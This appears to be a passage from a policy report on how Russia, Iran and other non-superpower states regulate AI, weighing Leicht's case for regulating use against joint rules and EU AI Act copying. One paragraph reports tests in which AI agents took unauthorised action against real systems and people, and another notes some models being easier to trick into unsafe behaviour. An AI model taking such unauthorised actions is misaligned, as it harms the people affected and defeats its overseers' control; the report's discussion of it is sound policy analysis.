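The most valuable benefit may be a protected market. From March 2027 the government can restrict certain uses to sovereign or national models. Interfax gives state information systems as an example, and Российская газета's *Григоренко* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce the models first in important parts of critical infrastructure.

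Information systems that process and store their data in Russia have until 1 September 2032 to comply if their foundation models exist or are in use by 1 March 2027. A ministry that already runs a document service on DeepSeek's open model in a Moscow data centre could therefore keep it for years, while a ministry that builds the same service later might have to buy from Yandex or Sber.

Private companies may otherwise keep using foreign models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that giving a foreign model personal data can count as a cross-border transfer, which the company must report to the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor. Foreign models remain in everyday use. The site Life.ru receives funding from the ministry that wrote the new rules for domestic models, but its report on those rules, *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026), has an illustration made with ChatGPT.

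Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT sector, argued that the law would entrench two developers, Sber and Yandex. InfoWatch sells security software, so she has a commercial interest in the stricter security rules she wanted. But the law's design supports her concern about competition. Few Russian companies have the money, computing power and data to build a foundation model, and the law gives those that succeed subsidies, state data and reserved customers. According to the AEB analysis, the competition authority could treat these developers as dominant companies, which would bar them from unjustifiably refusing rivals access to data.

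That analysis also identifies a threat from a separate proposal to add AI to Russia's list of strategic activities. Foreign investors might then need government approval to buy into companies that merely use AI components in their products. This requirement would discourage investment in Russian AI, which another law is meant to encourage.

### The approval process

The ministry published the draft by-laws for consultation on 27 November 2026. Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes how a developer would obtain the status. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would first test whether the model complied with the law and the "cultural context". If the model passed, the developer would apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government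 commission on digital development would make the final decision, on the advice of its AI subcommittee. Approved models would go on a public register.

For national models, the by-laws also require that the developer be able to freely retrain the model and change what it does. This is possible with an open-weight model but not with ChatGPT accessed through an online interface. CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) adds that the training must take place in Russia. Approved developers could use existing state datasets and request new ones, except for personal data and legally protected secrets.

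An expert interviewed for BFM.ru's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) fears that the bureaucracy will slow Russian models down. How serious this is depends on whether each new version needs separate approval. Developers release new versions every few months, so if each one needs an opinion from the laboratory, the security agencies and the commission, state customers will always be using old models. If one approval covers later versions, a developer could pass the values test and then change the model's behaviour.

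### What the law means by safety

Developers of sovereign and national models must take organisational and technical measures to keep the model secure, write rules for its operation, updating and withdrawal, and keep technical documentation detailed enough for someone to assess whether the model is safe to use. The law does not list the security measures. The duties apply only to developers that have the special status, so a company can avoid them by doing without state support.

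This is the reverse of the EU's AI Act, which imposes more duties on more capable models. Under the Russian law, a small model with national status would be subject to safety duties, but a far more capable foreign model used by a private company would not.

Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economic research centre, found that the law endorses a risk-based approach but, unlike the laws of Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru, doesn't define any levels of risk. The law has no general rules on assessing risks, publishing information about AI or paying for damage. Kasperskaya was harsher, saying that the law ignored security and gave citizens almost no protection against automated decisions.

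Neither the conditions for the status nor the developer's duties require tests for catastrophic risk. The March draft came closest, with a duty to disconnect a system in critical infrastructure when it threatened harm. The rewrite removed that duty along with the restrictions that companies disliked, although the duty would not have stopped start-ups from launching chatbots.

Russia will nevertheless have the developers, servers and technical documentation of its approved models within its jurisdiction, which gives it a means of control that most outside states lack. The Institute for System Programming has researched trustworthy AI for several years and could test for dangerous capabilities if the government asked it to. But Russia's current proposal uses the state's access to models to check legality and values, and the published procedure, as Sostav.ru describes it, does not include the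 security agencies' criteria.

### Iran: an organisation before a rulebook

An Iranian company can lose access to foreign AI because sanctions deter most foreign suppliers from serving it, or because its own government cuts the country's connection to the global internet, as it sometimes does and did during the war with Israel in June 2025. A model on servers in Tehran could keep working in both cases. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, made this argument when he presented the prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. A domestic model therefore also makes it less disruptive for Iran's leaders to isolate the population from foreign information.

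Iran's politicians have disagreed about who should run the programme. The state created a national AI organisation in 2024, but President Masoud Pezeshkian's government soon moved the work to a smaller body under Afshin. Parliament then pressed for a full organisation through the National AI Bill, and approved one in October 2025. Supporters can argue that a single body would stop ministries from buying scarce chips separately and building rival platforms. But a new organisation needs staff and money, and a government under renewed UN sanctions has little of either.

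After parliament's vote, the bill still had to pass the Guardian Council to become law. The Council, a body of clerics and jurists, examines every bill for compliance with Islamic law and the constitution, and can return it to parliament. The constitution also requires members who propose new spending to identify how to pay for it, a common obstacle for bills that create agencies.

The vote on the organisation settled an administrative question but set no rules on which capabilities developers must test or when they must withhold a model. A central body could take on that work later, and it would have few developers to supervise because the country has few large computing centres. But so far the debate has focused on supply and authority, with little attention to catastrophic risk.

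A 2026 bill that would restrict Iranian academics' contact with foreigners could undermine the whole programme. How much research it stopped would depend on what counted as contact and who could grant permission. A rule limited to paid work for foreign governments would affect few AI researchers, but one covering ordinary correspondence could apply to anyone who writes a paper with a former colleague in Canada, answers a journal's reviewers or reports a fault in an open-source model. Iranian developers depend on such exchanges more than most because they cannot buy commercial support from the companies that build the best models. The restrictions would also make it harder for foreign safety researchers to learn what Iranian laboratories are building, and for those laboratories to learn about newly discovered dangers.

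### Is this the Chinese model?

Russia's proposed approval process resembles China's rules in that both governments check whether a model's output fits officially approved values, and both keep a register. Chinese providers must complete the process before launching a public chatbot, whereas Russia would require the check only for subsidies and reserved contracts. A Russian company whose model failed could still sell it to private customers.

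The two countries also differ on labelling, which China made compulsory in 2025 and Russia has left to the user. China's measures concentrate on content, while Russia's law gives equal weight to who owns the developer, where the servers are and whether Russians can rebuild or retrain the model. These concerns reflect Russia's loss of foreign suppliers. China's Interim Measures have no equivalent of Russia's distinction between sovereign and national models.

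Russia has therefore adapted one Chinese idea, the official review of a model's values, and combined it with its own industrial policy. From March 2027, the government can resist foreign technology by reserving some uses for domestic models. Russia's system would resemble China's more closely if the government extended the reserved uses from ministries and power stations to banks, schools and online media, because the values test would then determine which models most Russians could use.

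Like China, Iran has long controlled the network through which people reach foreign services. It has not added a filing system for AI models comparable to China's, and a vote to create an organisation is too little evidence that it intends to.

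## Whether to govern frontier models at all: regulating use or negotiating jointly

Most outside states cannot follow Russia in reserving their markets for domestic models, because they have no developers comparable to Sber or Yandex. They will keep using American and Chinese models, and none of these states alone has much influence over the companies that make them. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concludes that such states should stop trying to govern the models and work on how their own societies use them. The competing view is that these states should negotiate jointly because they are too weak to bargain alone.

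### Leicht's argument

Leicht wrote *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) mainly for AI safety advocates, the funders, researchers and campaigners who focus on catastrophic risk. Many of them have tried to influence American and Chinese laboratories through other countries' laws or treaties. Leicht argues that this approach never worked well and now does harm.

Leicht argues that developers can't afford to build a separate frontier model for every market, so a law that sets conditions for selling a model in effect regulates how they build it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to resist such laws, and American companies can ask Washington for help. Leicht doubts that even the EU would enforce a very burdensome rule once the US government took a company's side.

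Leicht also thinks the conditions that let EU technology rules spread no longer exist. The GDPR took hold while few politicians were paying attention. Mid-level officials negotiated the details, companies built compliance systems, and by the time opposition grew the rules were hard to remove. AI has had no such quiet period, because governments treat it as a strategic asset and Washington watches closely who tries to regulate its companies. Leicht expects a Democratic administration to be no more welcoming to foreign rules. Nor does Leicht see treaties as a better route, because the UN cannot compel a great power to comply. A month later, Leicht predicted in *What AI Summits Are For* that America and China would govern the technology "unaffected by the rest of the world".

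The remaining premise is that safety advocates have limited money and staff, and lose influence at home when they ask a government to use its bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world. Leicht would have them help governments defend against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, prepare for income to move from local workers to foreign laboratories that local governments cannot tax, and avoid conflicts that uneven access to AI could cause. This agenda goes well beyond the duties that Vietnam or Peru place on deployers, since it includes defence spending, trade deals and industrial policy. Leicht treats a competent national AI strategy as safety work in itself.

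Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) gives another reason, drawn from events in the spring. When Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations in April, the first list had no company or government from outside the United States, and Washington objected when Anthropic wanted to widen it. By late May a handful of American firms had had the most capable model for two months. A country still asking for access to a model is badly placed to dictate how its developer should build it.

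### How well the premises hold

The evidence from Europe looks less one-sided than it did in January. The delays that Leicht cites mostly did not affect the AI Act's duties for models, and Leicht accepts that the Act's weaknesses apply least to those duties. The European Commission has also begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but answering questions requires little of a developer, so this doesn't test Leicht's premise, which is about an order that would force an expensive change.

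The premise should be stronger for outside states, since Peru and Kazakhstan are much smaller markets than the EU. Yet Indonesia and Malaysia won promises of safeguards from xAI by blocking Grok. Their demand was fairly easy to meet, and hardly anyone would defend the sexualised images they wanted to stop. What a government asks for may matter as much as the size of its market. A demand to withhold a whole model because of its hacking ability would meet far more resistance.

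Leicht's claim about separate models is also disputed. Even if developers can vary their paperwork by market, rules that require changes to a frontier model could still have worldwide effects. Schwab and colleagues, who treat Leicht's argument as the sceptical case that their study tests, also report a stronger view that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice already apply to the model itself, so the cost of making regional versions turns the Code into a global baseline for the companies that signed it. If that is right, Leicht is too pessimistic about Europe, but the advice to outside states looks better, because a Vietnamese user would benefit from European safety measures without any Vietnamese law on models.

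Political attention alone doesn't stop a legislature, so the premise about attention needs narrowing. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed its digital markets bill in December 2026 after a long and public fight with large technology companies, though it is unclear whether Brazil could enforce such a law against American pressure. Attention has also pushed governments with developers of their own towards checks on models. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a July 2026 commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, points to the American framework for early government access. It also notes that the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release, and that the Emirati company G42 increases scrutiny as a model's capabilities pass set levels. None of these examples involves a weaker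 state imposing a rule on a stronger one, so they fit Leicht's account.

The point about scarce effort applies to campaigners but much less to governments. A charity with ten staff must choose between lobbying for a treaty and helping a ministry plan for cyberattacks, while India's government can do both. A small foreign ministry that can't staff every AI negotiation is closer to the charity's position.

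Leicht's "middle powers" are also mostly rich. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written after Washington's June order cut off Fable, sketches how such countries could build a frontier model themselves for roughly $500 billion over four years. The EU, Canada and Australia would be the likely first members of the coalition, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited later. Leicht leaves open whether readers should take this as a plan or as proof that it can't work. None of the ten states this report concentrates on is in the proposed coalition. *Beware the Permanent Periphery* concedes that poorer countries have fewer options and usually lack strategic assets to trade. South Korea can offer its place in the chip supply chain in return for access to models, but Kenya has nothing comparable.

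In an online comment on Leicht's essay, Oladimeji, who has worked with the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that talk of existential risk sounds abstract and Western to Nigerian officials. They worry instead that Nigerian labour and data will enrich San Francisco while Nigeria gets the disruption. That matches Leicht's sense of what persuades governments, but Oladimeji disagrees that a country must choose between its national interest and reducing catastrophic risk. The comment is one person's account of conversations, though it comes from a country that Leicht's essays hardly discuss.

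### Dangers that arise before anyone uses the model

The most serious reply to Leicht is that rules on use come too late to address capabilities a model has already acquired in training. A Brazilian hospital can keep a doctor in charge of its diagnostic software, but it can't stop someone else from using the same underlying model to plan an attack, and that person won't follow the rules for deployers. Schwab and colleagues therefore argue that duties on use can't simply replace duties on development.

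Some harm comes even earlier, while researchers are testing what AI agents can do. Schwab and colleagues cite July 2026 reports in which the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during such tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. The agents had no deployer in the usual sense, because nobody had put them to ordinary work. If one of the affected computers had been in Nairobi, a Kenyan law on high-risk uses would have applied too late, if at all.

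This establishes that somebody needs to regulate development, but Kenya still lacks the means to do it, and Leicht could agree and still argue that only Washington and Beijing can. Leicht proposes resilience instead. A government that can't change a model can still pay for disease surveillance, secure its hospitals' computers and fund defensive technology. These measures would reduce the damage from many attacks, and a country needs them even if a treaty exists. But they don't make a model less able to help someone start an epidemic.

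Two proposals aim to give outside states influence over how frontier models behave, which Leicht's critics say is the source of the danger. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, raises the possibility that middle powers could open their markets only to AI agents that comply with certain standards. A plan from the research group Forethought would have these countries preserve as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to make sure that any superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. Both proposals require more leverage than a single outside state has.

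### The case for joint rules

Fairness is one argument for negotiating jointly. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a cycle in which the countries that build AI also write its rules. The "Global Majority" is their term for economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. About 84% of AI patents belong to holders in China and the United States, while only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. Poorer countries end up with models trained largely on other societies' data, and then with principles and laws that other governments wrote for their own conditions.

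The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped to negotiate it. According to Schwab and colleagues, five were Latin American, and none came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee in 2025, after the text was final. The treaty's legal effect may matter less than its symbolism. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) found that no signatory had ratified it by March 2026. UNESCO's non-binding ethics recommendation has the backing of 193 countries.

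Okolo and Raji make a convincing case that poorer countries lack influence, but giving them more would not necessarily produce rules on catastrophic risk. Their governments might well use it to ask for data centres, better models in local languages and a share of the profits. These demands are reasonable, and a bloc would probably press them better than any member could alone, but a deal that met all of them could still place no limits on dangerous capabilities.

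The Global Call for AI Red Lines instead starts with the dangers of AI. Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a short list of things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. The list could prohibit AI from helping to make weapons of mass destruction, copying itself without human approval or controlling nuclear weapons. A short list has a practical advantage over a full AI law, because governments that disagree about privacy, copyright and free speech can still agree that no company should release a model that will guide a terrorist through making a pathogen.

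With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement. Leicht thinks most powerful decision-makers have never heard of the call. He reports that its supporters believe a prepared text will be valuable when a crisis makes politicians look for one. Research by the British think tank Chatham House, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, lends this some support. The think tank expects serious coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist to build on. Leicht replies that no US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, even in a crisis.

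If the list contains only what Washington and Beijing would accept anyway, outside states add legitimacy and make it harder for a developer to move somewhere with laxer rules. If it goes further, they need some way to penalize the two governments for refusing. Leicht says a paper by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI is honest about how much pressure that would take, but considers applying it politically impossible.

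### What the forums can decide

The United Nations has the widest membership but little power to compel states. A 2025 General Assembly resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. The panel may not prescribe policy, and neither body may cover military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The panel can examine catastrophic risks, and its findings would give governments without their own laboratories a better source than developers' assurances. The American vote against a body that can only write reports is good evidence for Leicht's claim about Washington.

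In a June 2026 volume from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Li Yan, who works at a Chinese state think tank, argues that small groups should make progress first and then bring larger bodies along. Li also wants scientifically defined "red lines", so interest in them extends beyond Western campaigners. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) likewise argues for smaller gatherings of scientists over large summits tied to national prestige.

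India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, drew representatives of more than 100 countries, 20 heads of state and government, and over 500 business leaders, according to *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (Mishra, 2026). It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Over that time, the summits' focus moved from the existential risks of frontier AI to its practical effects (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of seven working themes in New Delhi, alongside others such as science, skills and economic growth (*AI Impact Summit 2026 aims for human centric impact*, Diplomatic Courier, 2026).

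Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration there. Frontier companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. Better testing could help Indian or Kenyan users a good deal, because safeguards that work in English can fail in Hindi or Swahili. But neither promise limits what a model may be able to do. An article in Foreign Policy pointed out that all the commitments are voluntary and called enforcement of the earlier promises from the Seoul summit "shaky at best".

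Leicht was discouraged for a different reason. *The Delhi Gap* describes a lively trade show with hundreds of thousands of visitors, alongside a serious conversation about frontier AI that hardly anyone joined except the AI companies and the American delegation. If that is accurate, it is a problem for both answers, because governments that don't expect much more capable models will neither prepare for them at home nor bargain over them abroad.

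China has gone furthest in building a new organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members after eight more joined. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Malaysia, Russia, South Africa and Vietnam. The list does not include Chile, India, Nigeria, Peru, the United States or any EU country. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the launch and said WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

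A council of members will take WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Its three priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN. The RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. The founding agreement mentions safe AI, but testing for dangerous capabilities is not one of the priorities. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve the agreement, and that WAICO was still preparing to operate fully.

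WAICO offers members things they want now, such as training and cheap models, without asking them to confront a developer. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, predicts that Chinese norms will spread more through this infrastructure than through any document. It adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. A member could therefore become less dependent on Washington but take on more risk of misuse. But WAICO is also the only new body in which outside states sit on a council with a government that has authority over frontier developers, so they could use it to raise catastrophic risk with Beijing.

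BRICS and the African Union have fewer institutions for acting jointly. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, China, India, Iran and Russia. Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Vietnam are partner countries. The group works by consensus and issues declarations. In their statement on AI, adopted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and focused largely on development, digital sovereignty and access to technology. Sharp rivals such as India and China can agree on these aims more easily than on inspecting each other's laboratories.

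The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 covers all 55 member states, including Kenya and Nigeria. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional instrument. Its four risk categories differ from the EU's. They are environmental harm, faults in systems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The strategy puts electronic waste and data centres' water use near the top, which makes sense on a continent where foreign mining and oil companies have left a great deal of pollution. Catastrophic risk is not one of the categories, so African governments that wanted a common position on it would have to write one.

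### Facts that would favour each answer

A costly European order against a frontier developer would be the clearest test of whether outside states can govern frontier models. If the European Commission gave way to American pressure, Brazil or Vietnam could hardly expect to do better. If the developer instead changed its model everywhere, a group of outside states could reasonably try to get the same result with a joint rule.

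Leicht's case would also be stronger if countries that left model development alone received frontier models early while countries that regulated it had to wait. So far, holding off on regulation has not gotten countries earlier access. Anthropic's first access list for Mythos left out every foreign government, whatever its laws, and the June export directive cut off allies along with everyone else. Leicht himself says Washington did not seriously consider the effect on allies.

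The case for joint rules would gain most if several outside states set the same condition for buying a model and a developer met it. The action against Grok came close. Indonesia and Malaysia acted within days of each other, but separately and in response to images that people had already made. An American-Chinese understanding on a few forbidden capabilities would also help, because outside states could then write the same list into their procurement contracts without antagonizing either supplier. If the two powers reached that understanding alone and kept the test results to themselves, other countries might be safer but could not check.

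## How far European, US and Chinese rules are being copied

An outside state might benefit from foreign AI rules without negotiating for them, since developers may apply the rules in every country or the state's own legislators may copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described both routes in 2012 and called the result the Brussels effect. Outside states have copied many of the EU AI Act's categories but hardly any of its rules for frontier models. The US and China influence these states mainly through products, money and trade.

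### The two routes of the Brussels effect

On the first route, a company that sells in many countries finds it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives the example of Apple and Google, which applied the GDPR's standards to their worldwide business. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists five conditions for this route:

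- The EU market is too valuable for companies to give up.
- EU officials have the expertise and power to enforce the rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is legal almost everywhere.
- Regulation does not drive much of the demand away.
- Splitting the product by market would be difficult or expensive.

On the second route, a legislature copies the rule into its own law. Companies that already pay to comply sometimes encourage this so that their local competitors have to pay too. Copying can happen even if no company has changed its behaviour, but legislators must trust the European text and the state must be able to apply it. Almada expects many countries to lack the technical and legal staff to do so. Companies may also lobby against a costly rule, and governments that value digital sovereignty may prefer to write their own rules.

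Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes the direct application of EU law abroad from the "Brussels effect", though people often use that term for any European influence abroad. If a European lender relies on a credit score calculated in Lagos, for example, the AI Act may cover the Nigerian company that produced it. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, expect European customers to demand audits and test results in their contracts even where the Act does not apply. They assume the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026, overlooking the delay to December 2027, so a customer who asks for that evidence now is preparing early.

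Some companies outside Europe appear to be paying attention to the EU AI Act. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But an American company that sells in Europe has to deal with the Act anyway, and the figure doesn't measure whether it treats customers elsewhere, such as in Kenya, the same way.

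### What legislatures have copied

Anda Bologa found few countries copying the EU's AI Act in a survey for CEPA, a Washington think tank. The survey is undated, but its contents suggest it was written in the first half of 2025. Peru was the main exception, and otherwise only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Britain, Japan, Singapore and several others had chosen lighter rules. South Korea had borrowed the EU's language of risk but capped fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. Bologa argued that few countries had copied the Act because it is hard to understand, the EU acted before wider international talks had finished, and companies must pay for assessments and paperwork before they can sell anything.

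Bologa's conclusion that few countries were following Europe no longer holds for middle-income states. The survey left out Chile, whose government had sent Congress a European-style bill in May 2024, and Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025. Since the survey, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed laws with European features, Peru has issued its detailed regulation, and Kenya and Nigeria have produced bills.

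States have copied the EU's rules for frontier models much less than its other AI rules. None of the three laws now in force includes the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which "converge on form, but diverge on force". Governments have adopted the idea of regulating models by capability, but seldom the detailed duties. Four in five of the bodies responsible for the rules had their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern. Many states have therefore adopted European terms while keeping their existing institutions.

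| State | Borrowed, or has in common | Changed | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | EU risk classes, provider and deployer duties, conformity assessment | Short official list of high-risk systems; self-declaration; no-fault compensation | Duties for general-purpose models; several bans that would restrain the state |
| Kazakhstan | EU risk-management steps, some bans | Steps apply to all systems; risk depends on the effects of a breakdown | Model duties; compulsory conformity assessment; fines in the AI law itself |
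| Peru | EU list of high-risk uses, most bans | Rights assessments compulsory only for public bodies; broad police exceptions | Model duties; power for the AI supervisor to fine companies |
| Brazil (bill) | EU risk classes, bans, the term "systemic risk" | Systemic risk means harm to rights; payment for training data; more individual rights | Compute threshold |
| Chile (bill) | EU risk tiers, bans, high-risk duties | Fixed fines; no prior approval | Compute threshold |
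| Kenya and Nigeria (bills) | Duties based on risk | Kenya: AI Commissioner and accredited auditors. Nigeria: annual assessments | Nigeria: proof that a new model is safe before release |
| India | Labels and embedded data for synthetic media, as in the EU and China | Platforms that ignore the rules risk losing legal immunity | General AI law; regulation of the underlying technology |
| Russia | Official check of a model's values, as in China | The check leads to state support and reserved contracts | Risk levels; compulsory labels; tests for catastrophic risk |
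| Iran | No clear borrowing | Central organisation before rules | Duties for developers; Chinese-style filing of models |

### Copied flaws and mutual learning

Wider copying of the EU's AI Act would not necessarily protect people better. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that it could spread a weakness in the Act. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. Those methods work when engineers can estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm, but less well when a system slowly narrows the choices of a whole group or harms someone's dignity. The Act also leaves providers and private standards bodies to turn vague requirements into software.

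Brazil and Peru can legislate on rights directly, so by copying the EU's AI Act they would accept a limit that applies only to the EU. Brazil's senators partly avoided this problem by letting people contest automated decisions and ask for human review. Kazakhstan's legislators made it worse, because under their law a system that discriminates can stay in a low risk class if it never breaks down. The danger that Almada and Radu describe is therefore real, but legislators can avoid it by adapting the text they copy.

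Crum thinks mutual learning describes the AI Act's influence better than the Brussels effect does. Crum draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", in which governments face the same problem but don't know which rules will work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to suit its circumstances. Crum expects this with AI because its risks are unusually uncertain, and because much of the Act sets out procedures whose content regulators will fill in later. Governments may converge on the rules that work, or keep different ones if their circumstances differ.

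The selective borrowing in the table fits Crum's account, and the EU has also borrowed from others. According to CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, members of the European Parliament who worked on the Act said that a G7 code from October 2023 directly inspired some sections. So far, though, governments have mostly read each other's laws and have had few results to learn from. The EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply, and Vietnam's main deadline is in March 2027.

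### Whether developers can keep European safeguards in Europe

For frontier models, developers applying EU rules worldwide matters more than other governments copying those rules, and it depends on whether developers can split compliance by market. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in an April 2026 article that they can, by giving only European customers the full documentation. Christoph contrasts this with the GDPR, for which companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store data and then had no reason to keep weaker systems for other countries.

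Schwab and colleagues contrast this view with an October 2025 article by M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. Iradukunda argues that the Code of Practice's safety measures change the model itself and so reach users everywhere.

The two arguments largely concern different duties. Documentation is easy to confine to Europe. The law firm Sidley notes that the Code's transparency chapter provides a standard documentation form. A developer can complete this form for the EU and send nothing to a Vietnamese customer. Reporting incidents to the AI Office and appointing an EU representative are just as easy to limit to Europe.

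Changes to training are much harder to limit to one market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering the training data among the possible safety measures. If a developer removes papers on making pathogens more dangerous before training, the model will contain less information on the subject for users in Lima as well as in Paris. Protecting the model's parameters from theft also helps people in other countries, since a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, signatories must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and safety measures, which a regulator in Nairobi can read for free.

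Developers could apply many other safeguards either worldwide or only in some countries. ALLAI also lists staged access, which a developer can arrange country by country. The law firm Kennedys says the copyright chapter requires technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright. A developer could train the model not to reproduce protected text, which would affect all users, or filter the model's output only in Europe. Even training the model to refuse dangerous requests costs less to vary between countries than the original training does, though the developer would then have to test and maintain several versions.

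Grok's developers have already combined worldwide and country-specific safeguards. In January 2026 X, the platform that offers the chatbot, announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including those in countries whose governments had done nothing. X blocked the generation of some similar images only in countries where they were illegal.

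Christoph accepts that frontier models could be an exception if the EU specifies early enough which changes it wants in the model itself. The Code gives developers some choice of safeguards, and the remaining disagreement is about which ones they will choose. A company worried about biological weapons might well filter its training data, because users can sometimes get around an output filter. For copyright or political content, a regional filter may be enough.

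Iradukunda's argument also applies only to companies that signed the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign can show compliance with the Act in another way. The research group interface expects companies that use alternatives to face closer scrutiny, which would make the Code the practical choice for most companies.

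A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. The Commission could cause a similar split, since its powers include restricting or recalling a model, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. If Europeans lost access this way, people in Peru could still use the version that the Commission had found too dangerous.

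Even the duties that are easy to split could spread if other governments asked for the same documents. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results that would state which version testers examined, how much access they had, which methods they used and which dangers they looked for. A regulator in another country could then decide whether the tests met its own standard without repeating them. Without one, a developer might have to prepare five different sets of documents. Vietnam already accepts equivalent international documentation for AI systems, so it could adopt the format for models fairly easily.

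Even when developers apply a safeguard worldwide, EU rules may not be the reason for it. Several frontier developers published safety policies before the EU's Code existed, and California now requires similar ones. A user in Hanoi may benefit from company policies, the EU's Code and California law, and their effects are hard to separate.

### American and Chinese influence

None of the ten outside states has copied California's duty to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. South Korea's compute threshold of 10^26 matches both California's and the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The match alone doesn't show which one Korean officials used, if either.

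American influence comes mainly with American technology. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a July report from Fudan University in Shanghai, traces it through cloud services, access to models, chip supply and technical standards. Investment strengthens this influence. By the report's figures, private AI investment in 2025 reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The report argues that countries with so much capital and so many developers can turn their companies' safety practices and testing methods into standards that others follow. A Kenyan bank that builds on an American model, for example, must accept the developer's usage policy, which Kenya's parliament never voted on.

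Even the EU may depend on American methods to assess AI systems under its AI Act. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* notes that governments have named few of the bodies meant to carry out these assessments. It predicts that assessors will fall back on benchmarks and tests from the countries where developers built the systems, mainly the United States. A state that copied the Act could then adopt both European duties and American methods of measuring compliance.

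The US government also uses trade pressure to discourage other governments from adopting rules it dislikes. Trump signed a memorandum in February 2025 against what he called "overseas extortion" of American companies, and that July US trade officials began investigating Brazil's policies on digital trade and other subjects. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has since passed its digital markets bill anyway. CEPA has asked whether a "Washington effect" explains why the EU considered pausing the AI Act. The EU later delayed its high-risk rules but gave other reasons and kept the obligations for AI models, so American pressure is at most a partial explanation.

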